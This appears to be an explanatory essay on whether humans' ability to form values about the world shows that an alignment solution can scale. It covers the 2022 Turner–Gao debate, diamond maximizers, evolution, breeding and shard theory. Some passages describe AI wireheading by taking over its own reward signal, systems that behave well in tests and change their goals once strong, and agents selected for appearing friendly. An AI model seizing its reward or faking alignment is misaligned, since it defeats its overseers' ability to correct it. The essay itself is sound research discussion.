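# Do people already solve alignment problems, and does that show a solution can scale?

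## The claim that people already solve alignment problems, and the objection to it

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial agent pursue what its designer, or the people it affects, want it to pursue. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the goal more briefly as AI systems that reliably do what humans want. A homeowner has the same problem with a builder, who can put in the kitchen she described or the one that earns him the most. In July 2022, two alignment researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, argued that the field was neglecting its best evidence, which is that humans are intelligent agents who come to care about particular things in the world. They argued that understanding how this happens would teach us something about building minds that care about what we choose. Leo Gao, a co-founder of the open-source research group EleutherAI, answered that people get by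 with crude methods that work often enough, while alignment needs a method without flaws. They disagree about whether anything that works for humans would still work for an agent much more capable than a human.

The argument uses four terms. *Reward* is the signal that strengthens or weakens what a learning system does. In a brain, innate circuits produce it. For example, sugar on a child's tongue triggers one of these circuits, which makes the child more likely to go back to the biscuit tin. A *world model* is a system's learned picture of what exists and how it behaves, such as the knowledge that the dog is still in the kitchen after the door shuts. A *learned value* is a lasting influence on choice that a system acquires during one lifetime or one training run. Caring about that particular dog is a learned value, since no gene contains a description of him. An *ontology* is the set of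 basic things and categories that a world model uses. A five-year-old and a biologist can describe the same dog using different ontologies, because the biologist's includes cells and proteins as well as dogs and people.

*Wireheading* means seizing the reward signal instead of producing the outcomes it should track. For example, an employee whose firm pays a bonus for daily steps might strap his step counter to his dog. The step count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants, which is healthier staff. It tracks health well enough until someone has a reason to raise the count without walking. Critics of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, have long worried about this problem. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists wireheading first among the reasons people call the method inherently unsafe.

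People appear to solve four problems that nobody knows how to solve reliably in a machine. One is caring about real things. A dog owner wants the dog to be fed, and a convincing video of a fed dog would not satisfy them. Turner's *General alignment properties* contrasts this with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which places final value only on its own observations. People care about the dog itself, even though they only infer it from observations.

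People also keep caring about things as their understanding of them changes. Physicists still love their friends after learning quantum mechanics, as Turner remarks, and children who learn that animals are made of cells stay interested in animals. Most people do not organise their lives around stimulating their own reward circuits, and most would refuse to press a button for bliss if pressing it killed somebody they loved, as one participant in the 2022 discussion pointed out. Many people also care about others far weaker than themselves, as parents do about infants, owners about pets, and some vegans about every farm animal alive. All four patterns have well-known exceptions, such as addiction in the case of pleasure, so the list shows at this stage only that people appear to solve these problems.

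### The diamond maximizer

Turner and Pope were arguing against a particular way of working, and their target was the diamond maximizer problem. The problem comes from *Diamond maximizer*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in April 2015 for the explanatory website Arbital. The task is to write a program that, on an impossibly large but finite computer, would turn about as much of the universe into diamond as any agent physically could.

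Why diamond? People often blame the difficulty of alignment on the complexity of human values, and Yudkowsky wanted a goal with no such complexity in it. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. An atom counts as diamond when it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's score for a whole history $h$ of the universe is then

$$U(h) = \sum_{c} \tau_c(h),$$

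where $c$ runs over all carbon atoms and $\tau_c(h)$ is the time, measured along the atom's own path through spacetime, that atom $c$ spends bonded in this way. With a goal this crisp, the designer no longer has to convey anything subtle. With a computer that large, nobody can blame a shortage of processing power either. And still no one can write the program.

Some of the remaining difficulties arise when an agent must reason about itself or about other agents that can predict it. Arbital therefore describes a simplified version of the problem, in which the agent's computer is outside the world it acts on and no other agents can predict it. The main difficulty left in that version is *ontology identification*, which means finding which part of a learned world model corresponds to what the designer has in mind.

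Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses AIXI to show why it is hard to give an agent a goal about the world, such as making diamonds. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs, and it favours those that have best predicted its inputs so far. If it sees through a webcam, a good program is one that correctly predicts the webcam's bits. The designer knows what those bits mean, but the program might contain an atom-by-atom model of the planet in any format, and there is no general rule for reading off how many diamonds an arbitrary program implies. If the agent is rewarded for pictures of diamonds instead, it will arrange for something to take over the webcam and show it such pictures, which is wireheading or close to it. Requiring every hypothesis to describe a world of atoms doesn't help either, because an agent whose goal mentions only indivisible carbon atoms has nothing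 left to count once physics replaces them with nuclei and quantum fields.

### The exchange of July 2022

Turner wrote the essay and credited Pope with the habit behind it, which is to take whichever part of alignment seems worrying and ask how people handle it. For example, some people value diamonds. Their genes and surroundings produced them, so there must be a step-by-step causal explanation of how they came to value diamonds, even if no one can give it yet. There is no such guarantee for AIXI, and there may be no neat way to make it care about diamonds.

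In much of the essay, Turner objects to the order in which researchers ask questions. He imagines telling a friend that he has lost his phone, and the friend asking whether he has checked one exact latitude and longitude. The phone could be there, but the friend has no reason to single out that spot. Turner thought that going from "build an AI that cares about diamonds" to "find the diamonds inside AIXI's programs" was a similar leap. He also expected the first machines with human-level general intelligence to acquire their values through a process much closer to a human childhood than to anything in the theory of AIXI.

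One reader objected that nobody values diamonds as chemists define them, and that the gems owe their appeal to clever marketing. Turner answered that he had just introspected and found himself weakly attracted to the idea of owning some. That doesn't settle much, because a person can want a diamond ring for the status without caring what the stone is made of. But another participant pointed out that the argument works equally well with dogs or particular people. Those are better examples, because someone who loves a dog plainly wants that dog and would not accept a fake.

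The essay centres on a thought experiment in which an alien says its people dealt with alignment some time ago. They never worked out how to read a learned world model, and didn't need to. They built "protein computers", which represent humans, trained them with something like deep reinforcement learning, and gave them fairly crude innate rewards, such as a circuit that responds to a certain kind of carbohydrate. Some of the computers even ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the approach works above human intelligence or on other hardware, but it leaves behind a few billion of the trained computers to study. Turner argues that many alignment researchers ought to drop nearly everything to find out how the aliens got that far.

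Turner admits in a footnote that the aliens aligned some of their machines on purpose, whereas evolution had no purpose. He calls this difference beside the point, and it is if the question is only whether minds with human values can exist. But it matters more than he allows to someone designing a mind, because aliens who produced the values they aimed for would have shown that this can be done deliberately. The billions of human beings evolution produced show that values about the world can form, but not whether anyone could choose in advance what those values will be about.

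Turner makes two other qualifications. He wants to understand human value formation well enough to build a machine that makes diamonds, and then to adjust the process so that the machine presses green buttons instead. He does not want to treat people as a black box and extrapolate, along the lines of "this worked for humans and dogs, so perhaps it will work for something a little smarter". He also accepts that human value formation may turn out to be too tangled to learn from, in which case researchers might do better with simpler agents for now. Even then, he would return to the human case with each major new insight from machine learning.

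Gao first made his reply in conversation on EleutherAI's chat server, then posted a version of it beneath the essay. In a later note on the discussion, Turner calls him by his handle, bmk. EleutherAI's retrospective on its first year reproduces the chat between bmk and one other person that the group grew out of, and the group lists its founders as Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao.

He agreed that whatever the brain is doing deserves study, but he objected to treating problems like ontology identification as less important. In his view, that problem could be trivial or extremely hard, depending on facts nobody knows yet. Turner and Pope had pointed to people who solve it in practice, but he noted that a problem can be easy in the best case and very hard in the worst. Alignment researchers almost always want an *airtight* solution, one that holds in the worst case, including in unfamiliar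 situations and when someone deliberately searches for its flaws. People, by contrast, "implement the kludgiest, most naive solution that works often enough". A *kludge* here is a crude method, or a pile of them, that works well enough in the conditions in which it arose.

Gao also defended the use of AIXI. No one expects a real AI to look like it, he said, any more than students of computational complexity expect real computers to have an endless tape and running times without constant factors. An idealisation is harmless as long as it doesn't leave out the thing under study. He also thought people fit the idealisation as its easy case. If the human solution carried over, that would mean somebody could search AIXI's programs for the concept of a diamond and find it with no special technique.

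Turner responded to the remark about kludges by asking, "How do you know that?" He doubted that "airtight" was a useful standard, and suspected it might be an artefact of the field's confusion about how alignment works. He wanted to use the principles that produce the human result in a different sort of machine, not to build an amplified human. He also disputed that people are AIXI's easy case. He did not believe that the genome contains circuitry that scans the brain for thoughts of diamonds and rewards them, so he did not think that what happens in people is an instance of the search Gao had described.

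Gao and Turner also disagreed about how much it matters to get an agent to care about the world at all. Gao ranked this somewhere between third and tenth on his list of urgent problems. Turner expected trained agents to care about some part of reality by default. He thought the important problem was getting an agent to care about a part the designer has chosen, because that tests whether outside signals can produce a particular structure inside the agent.

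After more discussion, Turner added a note to the essay saying he had not meant that there is no good reason to study ontology identification, only that the Arbital page reached it without showing the evidence. This concedes a fair amount, but a disagreement remains about where effort should go and what standard a solution has to meet.

"How do you know that?" was the right question, and it applies to both positions. Gao's remark is a claim about the mechanism behind human values, and he gave no evidence for it in the thread. But calling the mechanism something better than a kludge is also a claim about it, and Turner said he could explain only parts of how it works. Asked for an example of the kind of explanation he wanted, he gave a template with letters as placeholders. It said that people are kind because reward circuits A, B and C reinforced certain habits of thought, given childhood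 experiences D, E and F, at a stage when the brain had already learned most of its concepts by prediction. He and Pope were then beginning to publish their attempt at the rest of the explanation, called *shard theory*, which treats a person's values as many context-dependent influences on choice, formed by past reward.

### Three premises

If the human case is to show that a solution to alignment can scale, three things have to be true.

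1. People do solve these problems.
2. A mechanism that researchers can discover is what solves them.
3. That mechanism, or one adapted from it, works in agents far more capable than people.

In the third premise, a method is *scalable* if it still works, possibly after adaptation, when the agent is much more capable than a human.

The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Gao accepts a weak form of the first premise, that it holds often enough in ordinary conditions, and doubts the third. Turner asserts the first two but doesn't promise the third, and neither does his alien. Whether "often enough" is good enough, and so whether to demand airtight solutions, depends on how much harm a rare failure would do and whether something is searching for one.

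The second premise got the least attention in 2022, and it can fail even though everything that happens has a causal story. The weather has one, but it is of little use to someone who wants to change the weather. A designer needs an explanation short enough to understand, with parts that somebody can change on purpose. One sceptic in the discussion said he had never seen a truly mechanistic explanation of anything in human psychology. The mechanism may also lie partly outside the individual. The more recent *Alignment is social* describes getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. If that is right, social arrangements may produce some of what looks like a solution inside people's heads, and a study of single brains would miss it.

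### Birds and aeroplanes

Several comments under the essay compared alignment to flight, and most of the argument about scaling relied on this comparison. One commenter had written that plans relying on empathy were naive because an AI will not go through the evolution that gave people empathy. A defender of the essay replied that, by the same reasoning, aeroplanes could not fly, yet the Wright brothers built one without having to evolve a bird. Another defender added that no living bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics of a bird's wing also holds up machines that lift much more.

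These replies do refute two bad arguments. The fact that people's kindness evolved is not by itself a reason to give up on the human case, because an engineer can borrow a principle without repeating the history that produced it. Nor is the fact that people's kindness is limited, because the principle need not share the limits of the natural example.

The comparison with bird flight can't show that human values resemble the part of it that carried over to aircraft. Birds offered at least two things to copy. One was a wing whose shape and angle produce lift in moving air, which also works on an airliner. The other was flapping, which would-be aviators imitated for centuries with little success. Birds use both, and studying them more closely didn't show anyone which to keep until people had some theory of lift. We remember the wing because copying it worked. Caring about a dog might rest on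 something that would carry over to AI or, like flapping, on something that wouldn't.

Flight is also an easier problem in a way that bears on Gao's worry. A very capable agent searches enormous numbers of possible actions for the one that scores highest by its measure, so it will tend to find any flaw in that measure, whereas nothing in flight searches a wing for its weak points. How hard a process searches and selects among options by some measure is usually called *optimization pressure*. Researchers often count it in bits, where each bit halves the field, so picking the best of about 1,000 options takes ten bits. Some early aviators also survived their crashes and could build another aircraft. People in the field disagree about whether the makers of a very capable AI would get a second try.

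People tend to confuse three kinds of evidence here. One is evidence that a solution exists, meaning that an intelligent mind can value something beyond its own inputs. The existence of people who love dogs is about as strong as evidence of this can be. The point is also little disputed, since Yudkowsky posed the diamond problem to find out how to specify such a mind, and Gao never denied that people value things beyond their own inputs.

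Whether people are a good place to look for a solution is a separate question. A working example is normally a good place to start, but it is less useful the harder it is to analyze. One critic compared the essay to an announcement that nuclear forces hold an untapped wealth of energy, which is true but useless until someone says how to tap it. A defender answered that physicists had at least tried hard, whereas alignment researchers had mostly noted that AI differs from humans and moved on. That seems a fair description of the field in 2022. Turner admitted that he had been one of those researchers and that as late as 2021 he had thought people too messy to be worth studying. This neglect is a reasonable argument for putting some effort into studying human values, but it doesn't show what that effort would find.

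Both sides of the exchange offered little evidence about whether a solution would scale. Some people conclude from human cruelty towards weaker creatures that the mechanism would fail in a powerful AI, and others conclude from human kindness that it would hold, but both are judging the mechanism by the behaviour it produces, without knowing how it works. Better evidence would be an account of the mechanism good enough to predict where it breaks, or an experiment in which someone made a machine version steadily more capable and observed what happened to its values.

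One participant argued that the wide variation in how well people treat others shows that the process that makes them aligned has room for improvement. Picking the most aligned person out of a thousand applies only ten bits of selection to that process, yet the gap between that person and the median one is large. If the process had no room for improvement, people would hardly differ at all. The variation is real, and it suggests that changes to the process can affect how aligned people become. But it only shows room for improvement within the human range. Similarly, the tallest of a thousand people is much taller than average, but this doesn't show that a person could be ten metres tall. Picking the most aligned person also requires a test of alignment, and someone who was merely very good at passing such tests would come out on top as well.

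## Who is aligned with whom in the human case

Alignment involves a party that has a goal and an agent that may or may not pursue it. The premise that people solve alignment problems makes people the agent but leaves the other party unspecified. That party could be evolution, which selected our ancestors for *reproductive fitness*, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves compared with its rivals. Evolution has no goals, but people often treat fitness as if it were one. The other party could also be the innate reward circuits that shape what a person comes to value over a lifetime, or other people, whose interests a parent or a friend may or may not serve. Somebody can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and much of the argument about the human case comes from switching between them.

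### Contraception and the argument from evolution

Yudkowsky has long used evolution as a warning about AI. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argued that natural selection had optimized our ancestors for one simple, exact criterion, passing on their genes, and still hadn't produced creatures who want to meet it. People want food, sex and company, and those wants led to surviving children in the conditions where they arose. When reliable contraception made it possible to have sex without having children, most people welcomed it.

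His earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why evolution gave people many motives but not the goal of fitness itself. A brain can't pursue a goal it can't represent, and nobody understood natural selection until less than two centuries ago. So people evolved simpler motives that correlated with fitness. In the essay's example of someone who did care about fitness itself, a woman past childbearing would look after her grandchildren until illness made her more of a burden than a help to the family, and then she would kill herself.

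Yudkowsky also thinks the timing matters. He reckons that modern humans had been gaining abilities for some 40,000 years when farming arrived, and that even farming didn't break the link between what people wanted and what spread their genes. The link broke late, when contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst. If AI goes the same way, a system could behave well in every test while it is weak and turn out to have different goals once it is strong. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, calls this kind of failure a *sharp left turn*. The 2023 dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes his description of apes that eat and mate in ways that help spread their genes, and whose clever descendants "invent condoms" and fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of food.

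Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An alien who studied our ancestors might work out that they liked sugar, salt and fat, and still fail to guess that their descendants would love ice cream frozen but not melted. Sucralose is odder still, because it is sweet but lacks the energy that made sweetness worth seeking. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between an AI's training and its eventual wants to be just as hard to predict. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives a related comparison from the book. Nobody can predict from a person's DNA how they will behave in a wide range of conditions, and engineers know even less about how an AI's behaviour follows from its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

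Plenty of people do want children, but *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, argues that people care about proxies for fitness, such as love and family, and that hardly anyone cares about genes as such. It describes a technology that doesn't exist yet but looks physically possible, which would let people give up their genomes for longer and healthier lives. It predicts that people would take this trade, as they have taken every similar one so far.

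That seems true of most people. Adoptive parents already love children who carry none of their genes, and few feel that anything is missing.

### Judging evolution by human numbers

Jacob Cannell drew the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He measures evolution's success by the number of humans, which he estimates is more than 10,000 times what he would expect for a typical great ape species. He argues that failure would mean a species going extinct because it became too clever to bother reproducing. If that were common, we should find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations, but we have found none. He adds that people had something like condoms at least 5,000 years ago, and that some people, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, seem to pursue descendants on purpose.

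His critics replied that he was using the wrong measure of success. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species thrives. A commenter called TekhneMakre illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but every copy of it slightly lowers the fertility of the whole species. Gene B does the reverse.

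A simple model shows what happens to A. Suppose each organism either carries the gene or doesn't, and a share $p$ of them carry it. Non-carriers have $g(p)$ offspring on average, a number that falls as A spreads, and carriers have $(1+s)\,g(p)$. The share of carriers in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)\,g(p)}{p(1+s)\,g(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)} = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+sp}.$$

The harm to the species, $g(p)$, cancels out. With a 1% advantage, gene A goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, even if the population shrinks the whole time. Gene B disappears, although everyone would be better off with it.

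TekhneMakre, another commenter on Cannell's essay, doubted this measure because a gene could get a perfect score by spreading to every member of a species while cutting the species' population from a million to ten. Cannell replied that groups compete too, so a gene that ruins its hosts tends to die out with them. TekhneMakre agreed that this happens but thought that nearly all selection takes place between genes within a population. Other commenters argued about birth rates. One put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and expected people who want large families to eventually make up most of the population. Another answered that the people with the most control over how many children they have are choosing to have fewer.

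I think the critics have the better argument here, mostly because of another point TekhneMakre made. If you wait until a search is over and then call its most impressive result the target, every search will count as a success. The absence of ruins doesn't help much either, since we would also find none if no other species had ever been clever enough to build anything.

 

People, then, do not pursue what evolution selected for, and in that sense they are not aligned with it. It is less clear how much this tells us about AI. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala denies that fitness was ever the target. He argues that selection acts on particular traits and favours different ones in different surroundings, so thick fur helps in one climate and hurts in another. Someone training an image classifier, by contrast, always selects for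 sorting pictures correctly. If this is right, AIs should be more likely than people to do what they were selected to do. A commenter on Sotala's essay accepted most of the biology but still found natural selection a reasonable analogy. Human evolution does show that a process can select hard on a criterion and produce a mind that doesn't care about it. But it involved no precautions against this outcome, so it is little evidence of how often a designer who took precautions would fail.

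### Ice cream and the reward circuits

Pope replied in 2023 that evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. He compares the genome to the training code, because both set up a learning process. He compares the connections between neurons to an AI's weights, because both store what has been learned. Evolution changes the genome and has hardly any direct effect on what a particular brain learns. On this view, the human equivalent of a training run is one person's lifetime.

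This changes what both famous examples mean. A modern couple using contraception have new brains that learned from modern experience from the start, so they are not like a trained system now in unfamiliar conditions. A child who eats ice cream wants more because her innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat, which doesn't mean her training went wrong. Pope concluded that AI developers shouldn't reward their systems for bad actions. He admitted that this is harder than it sounds, since the reward often comes from another learned model whose quirks nobody fully knows.

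In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope makes a similar case about timing. He argues that human abilities rose suddenly for reasons peculiar to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on a large part of what they knew, knowledge built up over generations far faster than genes could change. AI training already keeps what the system learned at earlier steps, so he sees no reason to expect the same sudden rise.

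One critic asked whether his advice amounted to "use the true reward function", which nobody knows how to write. Another pointed out that developers don't choose every reward an AI receives once it is learning in the world. They choose the mechanism that produces rewards, but what triggers it depends on what the AI encounters, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and supermarkets later sold them ice cream. This objection is strongest for an AI that keeps learning after its release, because developers who retrain a system in batches can inspect the new data first.

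Pope is right that the child's liking for ice cream matches what her circuits reward. But those circuits are a poor guide to fitness where ice cream is easy to get. An AI developer has to choose a reward that tracks the intended goal, which is the step that fails in the ice cream case, and also make sure that training on that reward produces the intended values, which is the step that succeeds.

It is also unclear what it would mean for people to be aligned with their reward circuits. Refusing the bliss button is a failure if the goal is reward itself, but a success if the goal is the food, safety and company that the circuits respond to in ordinary life. Turner and Pope need the second reading, because they count people's reluctance to wirehead as a success. Even people perfectly aligned with the circuits wouldn't necessarily be decent. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient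 descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, notes that cheating, lying and humiliating others can all feel good, so parents sometimes have to work against their children's own rewards.

### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, thought the most important difference between natural selection and AI training was that nobody chose what natural selection would favour. He suggested animal breeding as a better comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes natural selection as ruthlessly competitive, with altruism evolving only under specific conditions. A breeder who wants gentle animals, however, can breed from the gentle ones.

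Christiano imagined a programme that bred humans for friendliness and *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction or shutdown. He thought it would quite likely produce friendly, corrigible people across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully at every stage, he thought it would plausibly break down only at "a level very far beyond current human abilities". He expected it to fail eventually but didn't say what would go wrong. He gave no argument for most of the points in that part of his essay.

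Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI learns how the world works, including the process that generates its training data, more readily than it learns a general habit of being nice. Likewise, an animal clever enough to understand the breeder could learn what the breeder looks for. Breeding could then fail, because choosing the animals that seem friendliest would also favour those best at pretending to be friendly.

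The reply to the 2025 book applies Christiano's comparison to dogs. It reports that, compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But a superintelligent dog might not want what we want. It might prefer to create owners who are better at loving dogs than any human, and get rid of humanity in the process.

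The same post argues that *gradient descent*, the usual method of training AI, should do better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the system's errors on its training examples. Language models can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genome contains. The post concedes that a model can represent an idea without caring about it, and that narrow training can change a model's character in ways people's characters seldom change. It therefore recommends studying AI systems directly rather than arguing about analogies.

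*Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website, lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the chapter's topics. One critic complained that he could find no answer there to Christiano's point about breeding. A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute, speaking for himself, replied with the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Nothing selected for how tigers look to humans. Similarly, an AI could have traits that none of its developers' tests measure. Dog breeders at least know roughly how dogs can vary, and they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

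The critic answered that training favours simple solutions, so the strange possibilities aren't all equally likely. Developers can also give an AI billions of examples of what they want, and nobody could breed a dog to speak English. But both thought developers don't yet know which examples would produce the behaviour they want.

In dog breeding, unlike in ordinary human development, someone chooses a temperament in advance and largely gets it. This is good evidence that selection can make an animal friendly while the breeder remains in charge. It provides much less support for Christiano's hope about abilities far beyond our own, because dogs have never been able to outwit their breeders or live entirely without people.

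### Is it a discovery that people act on human values?

To test the claim that innate reward circuits reliably give people human values, we need to know which values the circuits were supposed to produce. If we infer those values from what people do, people's behaviour will match them whatever the circuits produce. One sceptic compared this to a magician who lets you pick any card, looks at it and says he meant you to pick that one.

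The sceptic went through possible traits to show how little could count as failure. Empathy is common and good, so the process worked. Psychopathy is bad but rare, so the process mostly worked. Boundless compassion is good but rare, which isn't a failure because nobody expected it of ordinary people. Laziness and rudeness are common, so they are counted as part of normal human values. A trait that was both common and terrible would be a clear failure, but a society full of it would either collapse or stop regarding it as terrible.

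His opponent said that he was relying on brain science and machine learning as well as on behaviour. That is the right kind of answer, because the way to avoid circular reasoning is to identify the target without looking at the result. But it works only if brain science establishes what the circuits favour before anyone checks what people value, and neither debater gave an account that did this.

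Some observations avoid this circularity. People's values could have varied more or less than they do, so the amount of variation shows how reliably similar brains and upbringings lead to similar values, though not whether those values are the intended ones. People's behaviour in unusual situations is more informative, since they might not have kept their values there. Comparing what people say they value with what they do is also more informative, because the two can differ, as when a smoker says that his health comes first.

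The most useful test would be whether an outsider could have predicted our values from our innate rewards. The sceptic's opponent thought that an anthropologist who understood our reward circuits 100,000 years ago would have predicted loyalty to one's group, love of one's children and a taste for revenge. The sceptic replied that these motives help people keep influence in almost any society, so the anthropologist could have guessed them without knowing the circuits. He expected the predictions to fail for someone powerful enough not to need other people.

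Yudkowsky and Soares's alien fails where this anthropologist succeeds, but the alien's task is harder because it has to predict a particular frozen dessert without knowing that anyone will invent the freezer. An AI developer is better placed than the alien because she chooses much of what her system will experience. But she needs a more detailed prediction than the anthropologist's, since loyalty to one's group is as typical of warlords as of nurses.

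How people treat one another is easier to judge. A doctor can find out what a baby needs without watching its parents, so we can check whether they try to provide it. Most parents do, but some don't. This comparison is also the closest to AI alignment, which aims to make an agent serve somebody else. People often serve others, but unevenly, and laws, reputations and the need for allies make it hard to tell how much of their good behaviour comes from their values. The sceptic wanted to see what people do when nobody can impose consequences on them. He guessed that they are not reliably kind, although he admitted that people who get themselves into that position may be unusual. Hardly anyone gets the chance to gain enormous power by betraying others, so decades of decent behaviour are weak evidence about who would take it.

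## How genes can make a brain care about things outside it

A girl's genes were fixed at conception, before she had a brain. A few years later, some of her neurons represent her father and others her little brother, but which ones depends on what she has seen and on accidents of growth. Her genes therefore cannot contain an instruction to release reward whenever those particular neurons fire. Most children come to love their families anyway, and anyone who hopes to copy the human solution needs to know how that happens.

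Turner described the difficulty in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). An engineer who wants an AI to value trees faces the problem of ontology identification, because before training nobody can tell which parts of the network will hold the concept of a tree, or in what form. Turner argues that the genome has the same problem with the brain. The cortex probably starts out with more or less random connections, so genes can't specify a circuit that fires only when somebody thinks about death. They also can't specify one that detects a plan to cheat on a partner, a suspicion that a stranger is running a scam, or the difference between a real bear and a bear in a story.

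Genes can connect circuits to signals from the senses, because those signals enter the brain at predictable places. A circuit connected to the nerve cells of the eye could respond to cute faces by releasing reward, and Turner doesn't dispute this. But even perception soon comes to depend on experience. One commenter under the post cited a 1960s study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Across 16 societies, American undergraduates were the most susceptible, and saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

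Turner puts his argument as a choice among three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

1. AI developers can overcome the inaccessibility of learned concepts, and the genome has already done so.
2. The genome overcomes it in some way that AI developers can't replicate.
3. The genome can't directly address the great majority of interesting mental events, concepts and properties.

He believes that genes can't locate most concepts in the brain. If he is right, people get their values from fairly simple innate circuits plus learning, without any mechanism that looks up concepts. He expects that developers could then steer an AI's values by similar means.

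Genes could get around the obstacle if concepts formed in predictable places relative to one another. Edge detectors form where visual signals enter the cortex, shape detectors form further on, and perhaps the concept of a person always forms at some fixed distance from both. Turner's counterexample is people blind from birth, whose brains divide up the cortex very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. A commenter objected that nobody knows how a brain's layout relates to the computation it performs, so the example isn't decisive. It still counts against the simplest kind of fixed location, but not against the kind of circuit Gao had in mind, which finds a concept by what makes it active, wherever it is in the brain.

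### Three accounts of how a baby comes to love her mother

Take a baby who has to end up attached to her mother, rather than to women in general or to warm milk.

According to shard theory, a baby starts with crude innate rewards for milk, warmth and perhaps a smiling face. Much of her brain is learning to predict what she will see and hear next, and a concept of her mother helps with this because the same voice, smell and face keep turning up together. When milk arrives, reward strengthens the computations that were active shortly before, including her concept of her mother. After many feeds, that concept influences what she does. She is more likely to crawl across the room when she sees her mother there, and later she will call for her mother when nobody is in sight. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives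 an adult example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

On this account, no mechanism has to locate the baby's concept of her mother. Reward strengthens that concept's influence on her behavior because the concept was active when the reward arrived. But so were her representations of other things, including the ceiling lamp and the taste of milk. She also sees the lamp when no milk comes, so repetition should remove its influence. The taste of milk is harder to rule out, because it accompanies the reward even more closely than the mother does. Presumably some of the influences the baby acquires are tied to milk and others to her mother, and their relative strength depends on details of the brain's learning rule that nobody has worked out.

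*Shard theory*, a later post, compares the account with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the account's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the kind of learning by which a dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell. It also finds that the account leaves out top-down influences. For example, a woman who learns that she has a half-brother may start to care about him that same day, even though she has no history of reward with him.

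Gao thought genes could do more than Turner allowed. Genes can't specify where in the brain a concept will be, but they can specify what it should respond to. In his deliberately silly example, a genome encodes ten pictures of trees, and once the brain has developed, some circuit runs through the pictures and picks out the neuron that fires most strongly. Gao didn't believe that brains contain innate photographs, but the same search could use other constraints, such as how a concept behaves over time. These constraints wouldn't have to define the concept exactly, as long as no other concept fit them better.

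For the baby, the constraints might pick out whatever is active when she feeds, hears a familiar voice and smells familiar skin. Another commenter suggested that a brain could store the face a child sees most in her early years, or the faces of people who smell something like amniotic fluid, and link those faces to reward. The baby's concept of her mother would probably satisfy such conditions better than any other concept, and once it was connected to the reward circuits, thinking of her mother would itself be rewarding. Turner agreed that genes could arrange this, but doubted that doing so would locate the concept of family in a learned world model.

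Gao suggested that genes might even single out the concept of death, as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Pope objected that cultures differ widely in their notions of death, and that adults often have to tell children it isn't just a long sleep. He thought people fear death because it is bad for nearly everything else they care about. People can also dread things evolution never prepared them for, he argued, as he would hate his arm to turn into a balloon animal. Gao replied that people's concepts of death only need to agree on the points that mattered to our ancestors, such as that a dead lion can't kill you. Even believers in ghosts, he said, have to admit that ghosts find it much harder to do things like file taxes. But he conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears.

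Turner put the chance that methods like Gao's explain a significant part of human mental life at about 4–8%. He compared them to alignment proposals that nobody can refute on the spot but that fail when tried. In the post, his estimate of the chance that genes reach such concepts rose from under 4% to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, and fell to 3% in August 2022. He lowered it partly because of a 1950s critique of the idea of instinct. Pecking looks innate in newly hatched chicks, but the biologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced it back to movements that the embryo makes inside the egg. That seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, because a behaviour can develop in stages and still depend on genes that steer each stage.

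Gao expected genes to fix only a few things in this way. He chose the one of Turner's three possibilities in which the genome reaches learned concepts by a method that AI developers can't use, though he would have preferred to say that the human solution doesn't scale. He thought the same trick might well work on current neural networks but fail on a far more capable system whose concepts were strange to us.

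Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has the most detailed account, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, produces little of use at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and produces rewards and reflexes. It also has its own rough vision through the superior colliculus, which detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene, even in a baby who hasn't yet learned what a face is.

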